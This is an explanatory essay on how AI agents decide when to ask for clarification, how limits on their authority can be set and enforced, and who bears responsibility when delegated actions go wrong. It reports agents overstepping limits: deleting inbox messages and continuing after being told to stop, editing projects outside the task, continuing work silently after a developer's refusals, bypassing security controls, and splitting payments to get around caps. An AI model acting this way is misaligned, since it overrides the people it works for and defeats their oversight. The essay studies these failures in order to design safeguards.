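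**Staying within the task.** The constitution's standards for professional work include staying within what Claude has been asked and authorised to do. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should point it out but not necessarily fix it. OpenAI uses a chain of command to determine whose instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously. An agent therefore shouldn't expand its task because it thinks doing so would benefit humanity.

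**Irreversible steps.** The constitution calls for special caution about potentially destructive actions, because pausing is generally most likely to be worthwhile just before one. This is similar to the rule for when to ask, but without the numbers. The Model Spec's principle of minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, which covers irreversible steps among others.

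Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question while it continues other work, or make its choices clear and reversible. OpenAI's revised Model Spec adds a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop the model, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Anthropic's constitution likewise gives high priority to not undermining human oversight. But an agent can obey every order to stop without ever asking a question, so these principles don't determine when it should pause on its own.

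Both companies leave a lot to the model's judgement. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can act sensibly where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An agent needs more guidance on the cast list, where asking and guessing are both defensible, than on whether to ask before deleting a company's only database.

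### Do coding agents notice missing information?

Researchers can test an agent's judgement by removing information from a task and seeing whether the agent asks for it. In one example from *ClarEval* (2026), the task was to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting the list, and in which order. CodeLlama-70B, an older model, sorted it by ID number in ascending order without asking.

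Wrong guesses can cause many failures in these tests. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about two of the studies, reports that the baseline success rate in *ClarEval* was 9% with ambiguous instructions and 89% with clear ones. The missing details in these problems must nearly always have affected the answer, whereas many of the details people leave out of everyday requests matter much less.

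*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real software problems. A model shortened each problem's description, and a simulated user with the full version could answer the agent's questions. When agents had to ask questions, every model solved significantly more problems than it did from the short description alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as it did with the full description.

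When they weren't required to ask questions, the agents rarely did. In a second experiment, each agent received either a full or a short description and could choose whether to ask. Some instructions only mentioned that the agent could ask questions, while others strongly encouraged it.

| Model | Failed to ask when it should have | Asked unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral instructions | 44% | 8% |
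| Claude Sonnet 4, strong encouragement | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, neutral instructions | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong encouragement | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, either instruction | 100% | 0% |

When encouraged to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 got better at distinguishing complete descriptions from incomplete ones, Llama asked nearly every time, and Qwen never asked. A user who tells an agent to ask more questions may therefore get more questions but not better ones. All three models are now old, but the experiment shows why researchers have to count unnecessary questions as well as missed ones.

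The agents also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and gained nearly as much information as Qwen did with six. Other agents asked which files to change, which they could have worked out themselves, or about technical details the user might not know. Like the Sonnet models, the theatre's agent should look for the cast lists itself and then ask the producer which one is final.

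In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster had one agent write code while another looked for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of tasks with incomplete descriptions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports that an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8%, and one with complete descriptions solved 70.4%.

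The pair asked questions on 68.8% of tasks. It solved 77% of the rest, about the same as the agent that couldn't ask, so it seems to have skipped asking mainly when it didn't need an answer. It also timed its questions better, asking most of them in the early and middle stages of the task. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when an answer could mean redoing work.

Kimi K2.6, working as a pair in the same way, also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but it asked questions on 87% of them. It averaged 8.7 questions, compared with about three for Claude on the tasks where Claude asked. A simulated user answers at once and never gets tired, so the two look equally good if researchers count only solved tasks. A person would probably prefer Claude because it asks fewer questions.

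On a harder test, more recent models still failed to ask about most of the missing information. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones from *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which lists the questions each task requires. The models could ask up to five questions per task, but on average they asked only 19% of the necessary ones, or 24% with Edwards and Schuster's method. GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the necessary questions, although 59% of the questions it did ask were useful.

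Fang and colleagues' method tests whether a question is worth asking. Suppose the theatre wants a program that assigns seats, and the agent wonders whether to fill rows from the left or the right. It writes three programs for each option, then runs all six on the same sets of bookings. If the two groups consistently give different results for at least one set, the agent keeps the question as one it might ask. Otherwise it drops the question, since the answer doesn't seem to matter.

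This method clearly improved the models' results, but they still asked only 38% of the necessary questions, and only 45% of the questions they asked were necessary. The method can detect whether an answer would change the program's output, but not whether anyone would care about the change. Fang and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort, so they might identify more of the necessary questions at higher effort.

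These results are compatible with the much better ones in *Ask or Assume?*. *Ask or Assume?* counted solved tasks, and an agent can solve a task by guessing correctly or finding the answer in the code. Fang and colleagues counted questions, so a lucky guess was still a miss. Lucky guesses may satisfy a user who cares only about the result, but they won't satisfy one who wants to make certain decisions personally.

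Agents also seem to pay too little attention to how much damage a mistake could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 kinds of task in running live software, all modelled on real incidents. It varied how clearly the instructions stated the goal and the target, and whether they indicated how far damage could spread. Agents mostly acted on the wrong target when the instructions left it unclear. Cues about the potential damage had only a weak effect, although agents should be quicker to ask when more could be lost.

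### What users regard as overstepping

Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor. OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task.

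One student acknowledged telling an agent to send an email, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Permission to send an email doesn't necessarily include approval of whatever the agent writes. Pochampally and colleagues call the student's reaction "delegation regret", which means that users accept that the agent did the work competently but wish it had asked before acting.

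The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a five-point scale. The email averaged 4.65, and the other four tasks averaged between 2.40 and 2.85. The lowest score was for checking which file to submit as a final assignment, even though the researchers had considered this the highest-stakes task. OpenClaw only identified the file, so the students could check its answer before submitting anything. But the professor would see the email at once, and nobody could take it back.

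The email was both irreversible and seen by another person, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks (3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3 or more), so some of them may have wanted a preview because they disliked the text. They were also all new to this kind of agent. But a preview of a short email takes only seconds to read, so asking would be worthwhile even if mistakes were fairly rare.

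People can also object to an action that is easy to undo. When OpenClaw planned a two-day schedule, it also saved it as a file without telling the users, which surprised eight of the 20 students. Asking first would have been excessive for such a small step, but the agent could have mentioned the file afterwards.

Mittal and colleagues looked for such complaints on a larger scale. In the Reddit posts they collected, they identified 6,623 failures by agents and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups. One group, with 15.7% of the failures, covers agents that misjudged the limits of their authority:

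| What the agent did | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Worked on something outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have continued | 1.2% |
| Went beyond its role, such as editing when it should only advise | 0.8% |
| Started unnecessary helper agents or gave them too much access | 0.6% |

Failures to ask were more than three times as common as unnecessary questions. But people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a pointless question. Mittal and colleagues also found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many people in a separate survey had experienced it. In addition, users see every unnecessary question but may never learn about a decision the agent made without them.

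In the survey, 73 experienced users of agents each read about five kinds of failure and rated how serious they were. Unnecessary questions were among the least serious, averaging 1.9 out of 5, while bypassing a security control averaged 4.2. Participants considered a failure to ask before a consequential step both serious and hard to notice. Each kind of failure had only 14 to 17 ratings, but the results suggest that users would rather put up with some unnecessary questions than have an agent overstep. They may become less tolerant as the questions add up.

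Better questions would not prevent all of these failures, because an agent can ask the right question and then disregard the answer. In another 11.5% of cases, the agent departed from the expected course of work, sometimes after the user had approved a plan. In 13%, it ignored an explicit instruction.

When an agent had exceeded its authority, participants tended to suggest changing its permissions to prevent the failure from happening again. Across all kinds of failure, people who had only imagined the problem were more likely to suggest changing permissions, while those who had experienced it were more likely to change their instructions or check the work by hand.

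## How can limits on an agent's authority be set in advance?

An agent can misjudge when to ask, and a user can misread a permission prompt. If someone settles certain questions before the work starts, less depends on either of them. Suppose an online kitchenware shop has an agent that answers customers' emails and pays refunds. Its manager could limit the agent in five common ways:

| Design | What the user decides | What the agent may then decide | How it fails |
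|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Whether the proposed steps are right | How to carry out each step | The plan leaves something out, or the agent departs from it |
| Spending and access limits | How much the agent can spend and what it can reach | Anything within those limits | Small actions add up, or the agent uses its access for something else |
| Sandbox | What the agent can work on inside a closed environment, and what may leave it | Almost everything inside | Someone lets a bad result out |
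| Lists of allowed and forbidden actions | Which kinds of action to allow, forbid or refer to a person | Which allowed actions to take, and when | An action ends up in the wrong category, or the agent gets the same result another way |
| Checkpoints | Where the agent must stop for review | Everything between stops | The harm happens before the next stop, or the reviewer misses the problem |

Plan approval suits work with a beginning and an end. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so people do engage with them. But the manager might approve a plan to "refund everyone whose order arrived late" without noticing that the agent will have to decide what counts as late. An agent that answers emails all day has no single plan to approve, so it needs standing limits.

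A limit is much weaker if it exists only as an instruction to the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and carried on when told to stop. A cap in the shop's payment system would still apply whatever the agent did.

Even an enforced limit controls only where the agent can act, not what it does there. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its access allowed.

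The shop's agent could practise in a sandbox, with a copy of the order database and imaginary payments. It eventually has to pay real customers, though, and it is difficult to decide which actions to allow outside the sandbox. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that sets a similar limit. The agent can edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without approval, but needs approval to write anywhere else or to submit a workflow to run.

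There are also steps between a sandbox and full release. *How much can you delegate to agents?* (Yoon, 2026), a guide from the software company PostHog, describes how an engineer there used an agent to rewrite a program that handles every database query. The company first ran the new program in shadow mode, alongside the old one but without relying on the new program's results, then switched over in stages.

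Lists of forbidden actions can fail when an agent looks for another way to get the same result. If the shop forbids refunds over $100, the agent might pay a $120 claim in two parts. In Salerno and colleagues' study, a developer refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want products to let users choose between forbidding one action and forbidding a result.

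### The rules people write

Another group in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

This group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% for people who were asked to approve every action. Few of the unrequested actions went through automatically under the group's rules, since participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

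Yan added extra participants to this group after the random assignment, but the gap was at least as large in the original sample. It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more. They may have assumed that their rules already dealt with the worst requests. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

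An "ask" rule decides nothing in advance, though it may look like a cautious compromise. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and no useful ones, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't know what would come up that day, and a broad "never" can also block necessary actions. Across all categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the amount or the recipient, and a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can cancel them. The experiment didn't test either idea.

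### What practitioners will and won't allow

In Salerno and colleagues' October 2026 study of software practitioners, about half of the survey respondents (50.5%) constrained agents beforehand, for example by putting folders or commands off-limits. More (69.2%) stepped in while the agent worked, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 40.2% sometimes let agents run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers.

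They mostly agreed about which permissions were risky:

| Request | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Access with a clear boundary | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Something that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
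| Full administrator access | Would never grant | 56.1% |

Practitioners work out what an agent is doing mainly from what they can see, such as changed files and logs. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Several interviewees were unsure how agents chose their actions or used data. This uncertainty may be one reason 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents can access.

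The respondents volunteered and reported their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to other developers. People who say "never" may also change their minds. In 56 cases in Yan's experiment, someone said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, but their rules left the decision until later. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. Someone who is sure about a limit should therefore put it in the settings before the decision comes up.

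### A policy for refunds

Yoon suggests deciding how much to delegate by asking whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. The agent can work alone if both are true, but should only assist if neither is. Work that is hard to check but easy to undo needs a person's judgement, while work that is easy to check but hard to undo needs a final safeguard before it takes effect.

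The shop can apply these questions to refunds. A claim is easy to check if the warehouse has scanned the returned item, and hard to check if there is only the customer's account. The shop can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, but money sent to a card is hard to get back. The manager adds limits by amount:

| | The warehouse has the item | There is only the customer's account |
|---|---|---|
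| Store credit | Agent decides up to $200 | Agent decides up to $50 |
| Card refund | Agent decides up to $100 | Agent decides up to $20 |

Above these amounts, the agent prepares the refund and an employee approves it. Refunds on the same order count together, so the agent can't split a large one. The payment system enforces these rules, a limit of $1,000 a day, and a ban on refunding more than the customer paid.

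If the manager relied only on Yoon's questions, the agent would have no authority over the bottom-right box, where claims are hard to check and payments are hard to reverse. The manager still allows small payments there because checking every small claim would cost more than paying the occasional false one.

A customer returns a $60 pan and asks for a refund to their card. The warehouse has scanned the pan and the amount is under $100, so the agent issues the refund without anyone at the shop needing to see the request.

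A customer writes that a $140 coffee machine arrived broken, attaches a photo and asks for a card refund. The agent can't issue the refund on its own, so it collects the order, the photo and the delivery record for an employee, who notices that the photo shows a different model. The policy works here only because the employee looks carefully.

One afternoon, 40 customers write that the handle has come off their $18 kettle. Each claim is under $20 and the total of $720 is within the daily limit, so the agent pays them all. Every refund follows the policy, but the shop keeps selling a kettle that could scald someone.

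The manager wrote the policy to prevent bad payments and didn't think of refunds as a source of information about products. A lower limit would have helped only by accident. The shop needs a rule that the agent must alert the manager if, say, three customers report the same fault within a week. A person then has to investigate, because the same pattern could also mean that people have discovered the shop pays small claims without checking.

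### Where to put checkpoints

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the checkpoints that would save users the most time. They first watched eight people use existing agents, which mostly left checking until the end. Seven of them disliked this. When the result was wrong, they usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything that followed.

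The researchers built a model of this pattern. It uses the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time needed to check a step, find a faulty one and redo it. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks that finishes the task fastest. Frequent checks take time but limit how far a mistake can spread. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error.

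In an experiment with simulated agents, 48 people did shopping, image-editing and game tasks both with these checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. 81% of participants preferred them, and 77% didn't find them disruptive.

The benefit depended on when the agent made its mistake. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. If the agent makes a mistake at step two of a ten-step task and the user finds it at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. A checkpoint after step five reduces that to four. If the mistake comes at step nine, the agent has to redo two steps either way, so the checkpoint only adds time.

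These results support checking early, so that the user loses little time if the agent has misunderstood the task. They don't show that the schedule was the best one, because the experiment compared it only with a single check at the end. Nearly every trial contained an error, so checkpoints would save less time with a more reliable agent.

The model counts only time and treats a mistake as something the agent can redo. Following it could therefore mean skipping a check just before a payment if the agent is usually right. Zhou and colleagues leave compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to future research. For now, it is sensible to place some checkpoints where they save time and others immediately before anything irreversible. The shop's employee should see the coffee machine claim before any money is sent, even if this slows the average refund.

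### Vendors, administrators and users

Several parties usually set an agent's limits. The company that sells the refund agent might stop it from sending money to any card other than the one the customer used. The shop's manager, as administrator, sets the dollar limits. An employee using the agent can tell it to refer every claim from a particular customer, but can't raise the $100 limit.

Several people can set limits on the same agent if each can tighten the limits set above them but not loosen them. In the system that Yan built to enforce users' rules, the strictest applicable rule takes precedence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* likewise caps an agent's authority at a ceiling declared by the responsible person or organisation. One drawback is that the employee who first notices a badly chosen limit may have no power to change it. People may also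 rely on each other to set the limits. For example, the vendor may expect the manager to choose a daily limit, while the manager assumes that the product came with a sensible one.

The vendor's default matters most when customers leave it unchanged, as many do. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active users had written no rules allowing commands, and about half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents did not report constraining agents in advance. Suppose 1,000 shops buy the refund agent and 900 never open its settings. If the vendor raises the default limit from $20 to $100, it changes the policy at those 900 shops without any decision by their managers.

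Default limits should be safe for someone who never changes them, especially for irreversible actions. But a default that makes the agent ask for approval of every $5 refund may lead managers to turn off all the limits.

Designers also have to decide what happens when no rule applies. In Yan's experiment, five of the 18 actions belonged to none of the four categories and went ahead automatically. Yan's working system instead asks the user when there is no rule, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* forbids consequential actions that nobody has explicitly permitted. This default can matter more than the rules because it applies to every action they leave out.

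Sorting actions into categories can also go wrong. Yan's system uses a model to judge what each tool does. In a test of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% it should have allowed. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

### Moving supervision into planning and learning

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue for what they call anticipatory oversight, in which much of the supervision happens before the agent acts and after it has finished. Approving each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and looking only at overall results may reveal harm too late.

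The user starts by writing an agenda with four kinds of content. For the refund agent, it might include:

- **Purposes:** put things right for customers, and find out about faulty products.
- **Boundaries:** the amounts and bans in the refund policy.
- **Considerations:** treat new and regular customers alike, and be generous to anyone who has waited a long time.
- **Triggers for handing over:** several reports of the same fault, a threat of legal action, or a case unlike any before.

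The agent then works within the agenda, and the user later inspects its work and revises the agenda for the next round. The triggers bring a person back during the work, so anticipatory oversight supplements live supervision.

Baum and colleagues' main example is an agent that manages the emails and meetings of a professor who leads a research group. Each time the agent declines a meeting, the decision seems reasonable, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to students, even though the professor considers supervising them a duty. The professor can see this pattern only by looking at the whole week, and may realise only then that the agenda should have put students first.

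Baum and colleagues largely accept the objection that no plan can contain everything a user wants. People often discover what they care about only when a case comes up, and a new fact can overturn a previously sensible rule. The professor may be happy for the agent to decline journalists' requests until one comes from an old collaborator who is writing an article. Adding an exception solves that case, but others will always come up. Baum and colleagues therefore want an agenda that gives reasons as well as rules, marks what is still undecided, and is easy to revise.

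This works well for decisions that are frequent, small and reversible. The professor can apologise to the students and see them next week. It works much less well when the first mistake is serious, because the user learns what the agenda lacked only after the harm. The refund agent's purposes might have led it to report the kettles, but a manager who hadn't thought of faulty products might not have written that purpose down either. Irreversible actions therefore still need firm limits or a person's approval.

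Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. A manager could sign off a weekly log without reading it, just as users approve prompts without reading them. Inspection requires regular time and attention, as well as tools that reveal patterns across many actions. They argue that organisations should postpone high-risk uses if agents can't reliably follow an agenda or leave records that people can inspect. Their account is philosophical, and they did not test whether people who use agendas and inspection records catch more problems.

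### Should a reliable agent get more freedom?

Yoon argues that the decision to delegate depends on the task, not on how good the model is. This is a useful warning, since a better model doesn't make a card payment reversible. But reliability still matters for the small refunds the shop pays without checking, because the shop loses less when the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose that an agent should earn autonomy separately for each skill. The agent starts by observing, then drafts work for full review, then proposes actions for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To move up after the first stage, it must need fewer corrections than before and stay below a set correction rate, and a person must explicitly authorise the move. If the quality of its work drops, the system moves it down automatically. Their small pilot used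 a model to score the quality of written advice, so it didn't test whether agents promoted this way are safe.

A short record of success proves very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives a formula for the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out. With 95% confidence, that rate ε after N successes in a row satisfies:

(1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05

After ten refunds without a mistake, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the shop would need 299 correct refunds in a row. Even then, an agent that handles 100 refunds a day could average one mistake a day. This calculation also assumes that the refunds are independent. If most of the 299 were for the same model of pan, they would be weak evidence of how well the agent handles refunds for coffee machines.

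The record may also reflect the reviewer's work more than the agent's. If an employee corrects every refund amount before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, even though the agent got every amount wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends counting both the proposals that people approved without changes and later reversals. If employees make fewer corrections but the shop reverses more refunds, the employees have probably stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to test this.

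The shop could get better evidence by having employees decide a random sample of claims before they see the agent's answers, then comparing their decisions with the agent's. This takes longer than approving the agent's proposals, but it prevents a tired employee from simply agreeing with the agent.

### What still counts after a model update

An agent's good record may no longer apply after the vendor replaces its model, because the new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one never made. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists other changes that can make an old permission out of date. The agent may get new tools, start using helper agents, move to a riskier stage of the task, or lose a safeguard. It may also save outside text as a lasting instruction. For example, if the refund agent stores a customer's claim that "the shop always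 refunds postage", it may start to treat other customers differently.

An agent may need less authority when its surroundings change, even if the agent itself stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent tested in normal markets. After a severe disruption, the test results are still accurate, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. The system would reduce the agent's authority, for example by lowering its limits or requiring approval, and would recheck orders that it had approved but not yet sent. The framework's own tests covered only simulated trading.

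Several recent proposals make an agent's autonomy depend on repeatable tests. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatically demoting a coding agent if a model upgrade makes its results worse. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes keeping every past failure as a permanent test case. The agent passes a case only if it succeeds in every one of several trials, and it must pass all the cases that concern safety or the limits of its authority. Even an agent that respects its limits in 99% of trials has only a 90% chance of passing one case with ten trials, and less than a 1% chance of passing 50 such cases.

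After an update, the shop could rerun its saved cases, including the 40 kettles, with simulated payments. If the new model passes, employees could approve its refunds for a while and compare a sample with their own decisions. The shop could then let the agent issue refunds without approval again, one box of the policy at a time, starting with store credit for returned items. Passing would not prove that the agent can handle a new kind of problem, so the shop would still need the alerts and the daily limit.

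Zhang and Zhang argue that good performance should never raise the highest limit by itself. The agent may have produced much of the evidence in its own favour, and even an accurate record of small refunds doesn't show how it would respond to someone trying to trick it into a large one. Under their approach, the refund agent could earn the right to use more of its $1,000 a day, but only the manager could raise that limit.

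## Who is responsible when a delegated action goes wrong?

The question of who is responsible for an agent's mistake can mean who caused it, who deserves blame, or who has to pay. These questions often have different answers.

For example, the manager of a veterinary practice asks an agent to clear out old appointment records. The agent writes a program and asks permission to run it, and the manager clicks "approve". The program deletes the appointments along with the vaccination histories of 400 animals, because the practice keeps both in the same table. There is no recent backup, so several owners have to pay for blood tests to find out whether their pets are still protected.

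Many things caused this loss, including the agent's program, the manager's click, the vendor's uninformative prompt and the practice owner's failure to arrange backups. Moral responsibility is narrower, because someone can contribute to harm without doing anything wrong. Legal responsibility depends on rules, which sometimes make a blameless person pay. An employer, for instance, usually has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work. The agent has no money and no legal standing, so any compensation has to come from people or companies.

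### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. Matthias held that people are responsible for an action only if they have control over it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because the manual explains what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

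A learning machine doesn't fit either case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that they miss an important meeting. Nobody told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Human supervision may not help, because some machines work too fast for people to monitor or have more information than their supervisors. Matthias thinks that society won't give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

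Unlike the lift, most of today's agents use a model that stays the same between updates. But their behaviour also depends on instructions, files and web pages that the developer never sees, which makes particular mistakes just as hard to predict.

The weaker step in the argument is from "nobody could have predicted this error" to "nobody is responsible". The vendor of the veterinary practice's agent could have known that agents with database access sometimes delete the wrong thing, and made deletions reversible, even though it could not have known that this agent would delete these vaccination histories. Matthias rightly replies that statistics about a machine's reliability don't guarantee that it will avoid errors, but people can be responsible for taking a known risk without knowing when it will cause harm. Matthias accepts a similar point in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible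 for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to explaining a failure by calling the agent "autonomous", because the word draws attention away from the human decisions behind the failure. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can work without instructions at each step, while moral philosophers use the word for the ability to act on principles one has thought about and accepted, which current AI systems lack. If an agent deletes a live database, someone trained it, someone decided to use it, and someone gave it permission to delete the database.

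This is a good reason to examine the human decisions, but each of them may have been reasonable. In some cases, nobody will deserve blame for the harm. Matthias points out that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, so the victims can receive compensation even if nobody was at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

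Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began.

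Certification can also leave the human to blame. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research shows that people handle such sudden handovers badly. But if the pilot fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be blamed. A permission prompt could have the same effect if a vendor considers its job done once the prompt appears.

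In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

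The safety driver was looking down before the crash, and the operators at Three Mile Island did shut off the pumps. Elish argues that people in their position receive more blame than their share of control justifies, not that they are blameless. She is writing about public perceptions, mostly in the United States, and not about legal liability.

She gives one example in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way to know about the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known. Users of agents are in a weaker position because a record often shows that they approved the action. The veterinary practice's log will show the manager's click more clearly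 than the vendor's decision to leave the list of affected tables out of the prompt.

### Does clicking "approve" make the user responsible?

The manager could have stopped the program but let it run. People are often bound by contracts they signed without reading, so it may seem fair to hold users to their approvals in the same way. Otherwise, users could benefit from an agent's work and disown all its mistakes.

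Someone is responsible for a choice only if they had a real chance to notice the problem and act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed this point for autonomous weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), but intended it to apply more widely. A person can be part of a process without controlling it, for example if they lack information or can influence only an unimportant part. Even someone who can affect the result may not understand what the system can do, or may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances.

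They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system.

The veterinary practice's agent fails the tracking condition, because the practice had good reasons to keep its medical records and the agent did not respond to them. The manager's approval doesn't change this, so approval isn't sufficient for meaningful control. An agent that refused to delete medical records without a backup would do better even if it never asked for approval, so approval isn't always necessary either. Tracing requires only one responsible human, which makes the conditions less helpful for deciding how much responsibility the manager,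 the practice owner and the vendor each bear.

Users' responsibility for an action they approve should depend on what the prompt showed them. A manager who cannot read code had little chance of noticing the danger if the practice's prompt showed only the name of a program, but a good chance if it read "permanently delete 400 vaccination histories". The low detection rate in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands doesn't excuse everyone who misses a clear warning, since a common mistake can still be careless. But a vendor that knows users miss most dangerous commands has little excuse for making their approval its main safeguard.

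One could counter that users choose to delegate and benefit from it. The manager may have had no chance to spot the error in the prompt, but could have backed up the database first. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep has no control when the car crashes, but is responsible for setting off while exhausted.

The argument from benefit is strong when the user freely chose the agent, understood the risk and could easily have reduced it. It is weaker for an employee whose boss requires everyone to use an agent, because the employer made the choice and probably gets most of the benefit. The vendor also gains. The pet owners didn't choose the agent or have any say in its settings. The argument therefore supports making the practice or the vendor compensate the owners more than it supports blaming the manager.

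### Whom do people blame?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people assign blame as an AI system makes more of the decisions. About 160 people in the UK and the US read one of three stories in which an AI system makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. They then rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, each from 0 to 100.

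| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

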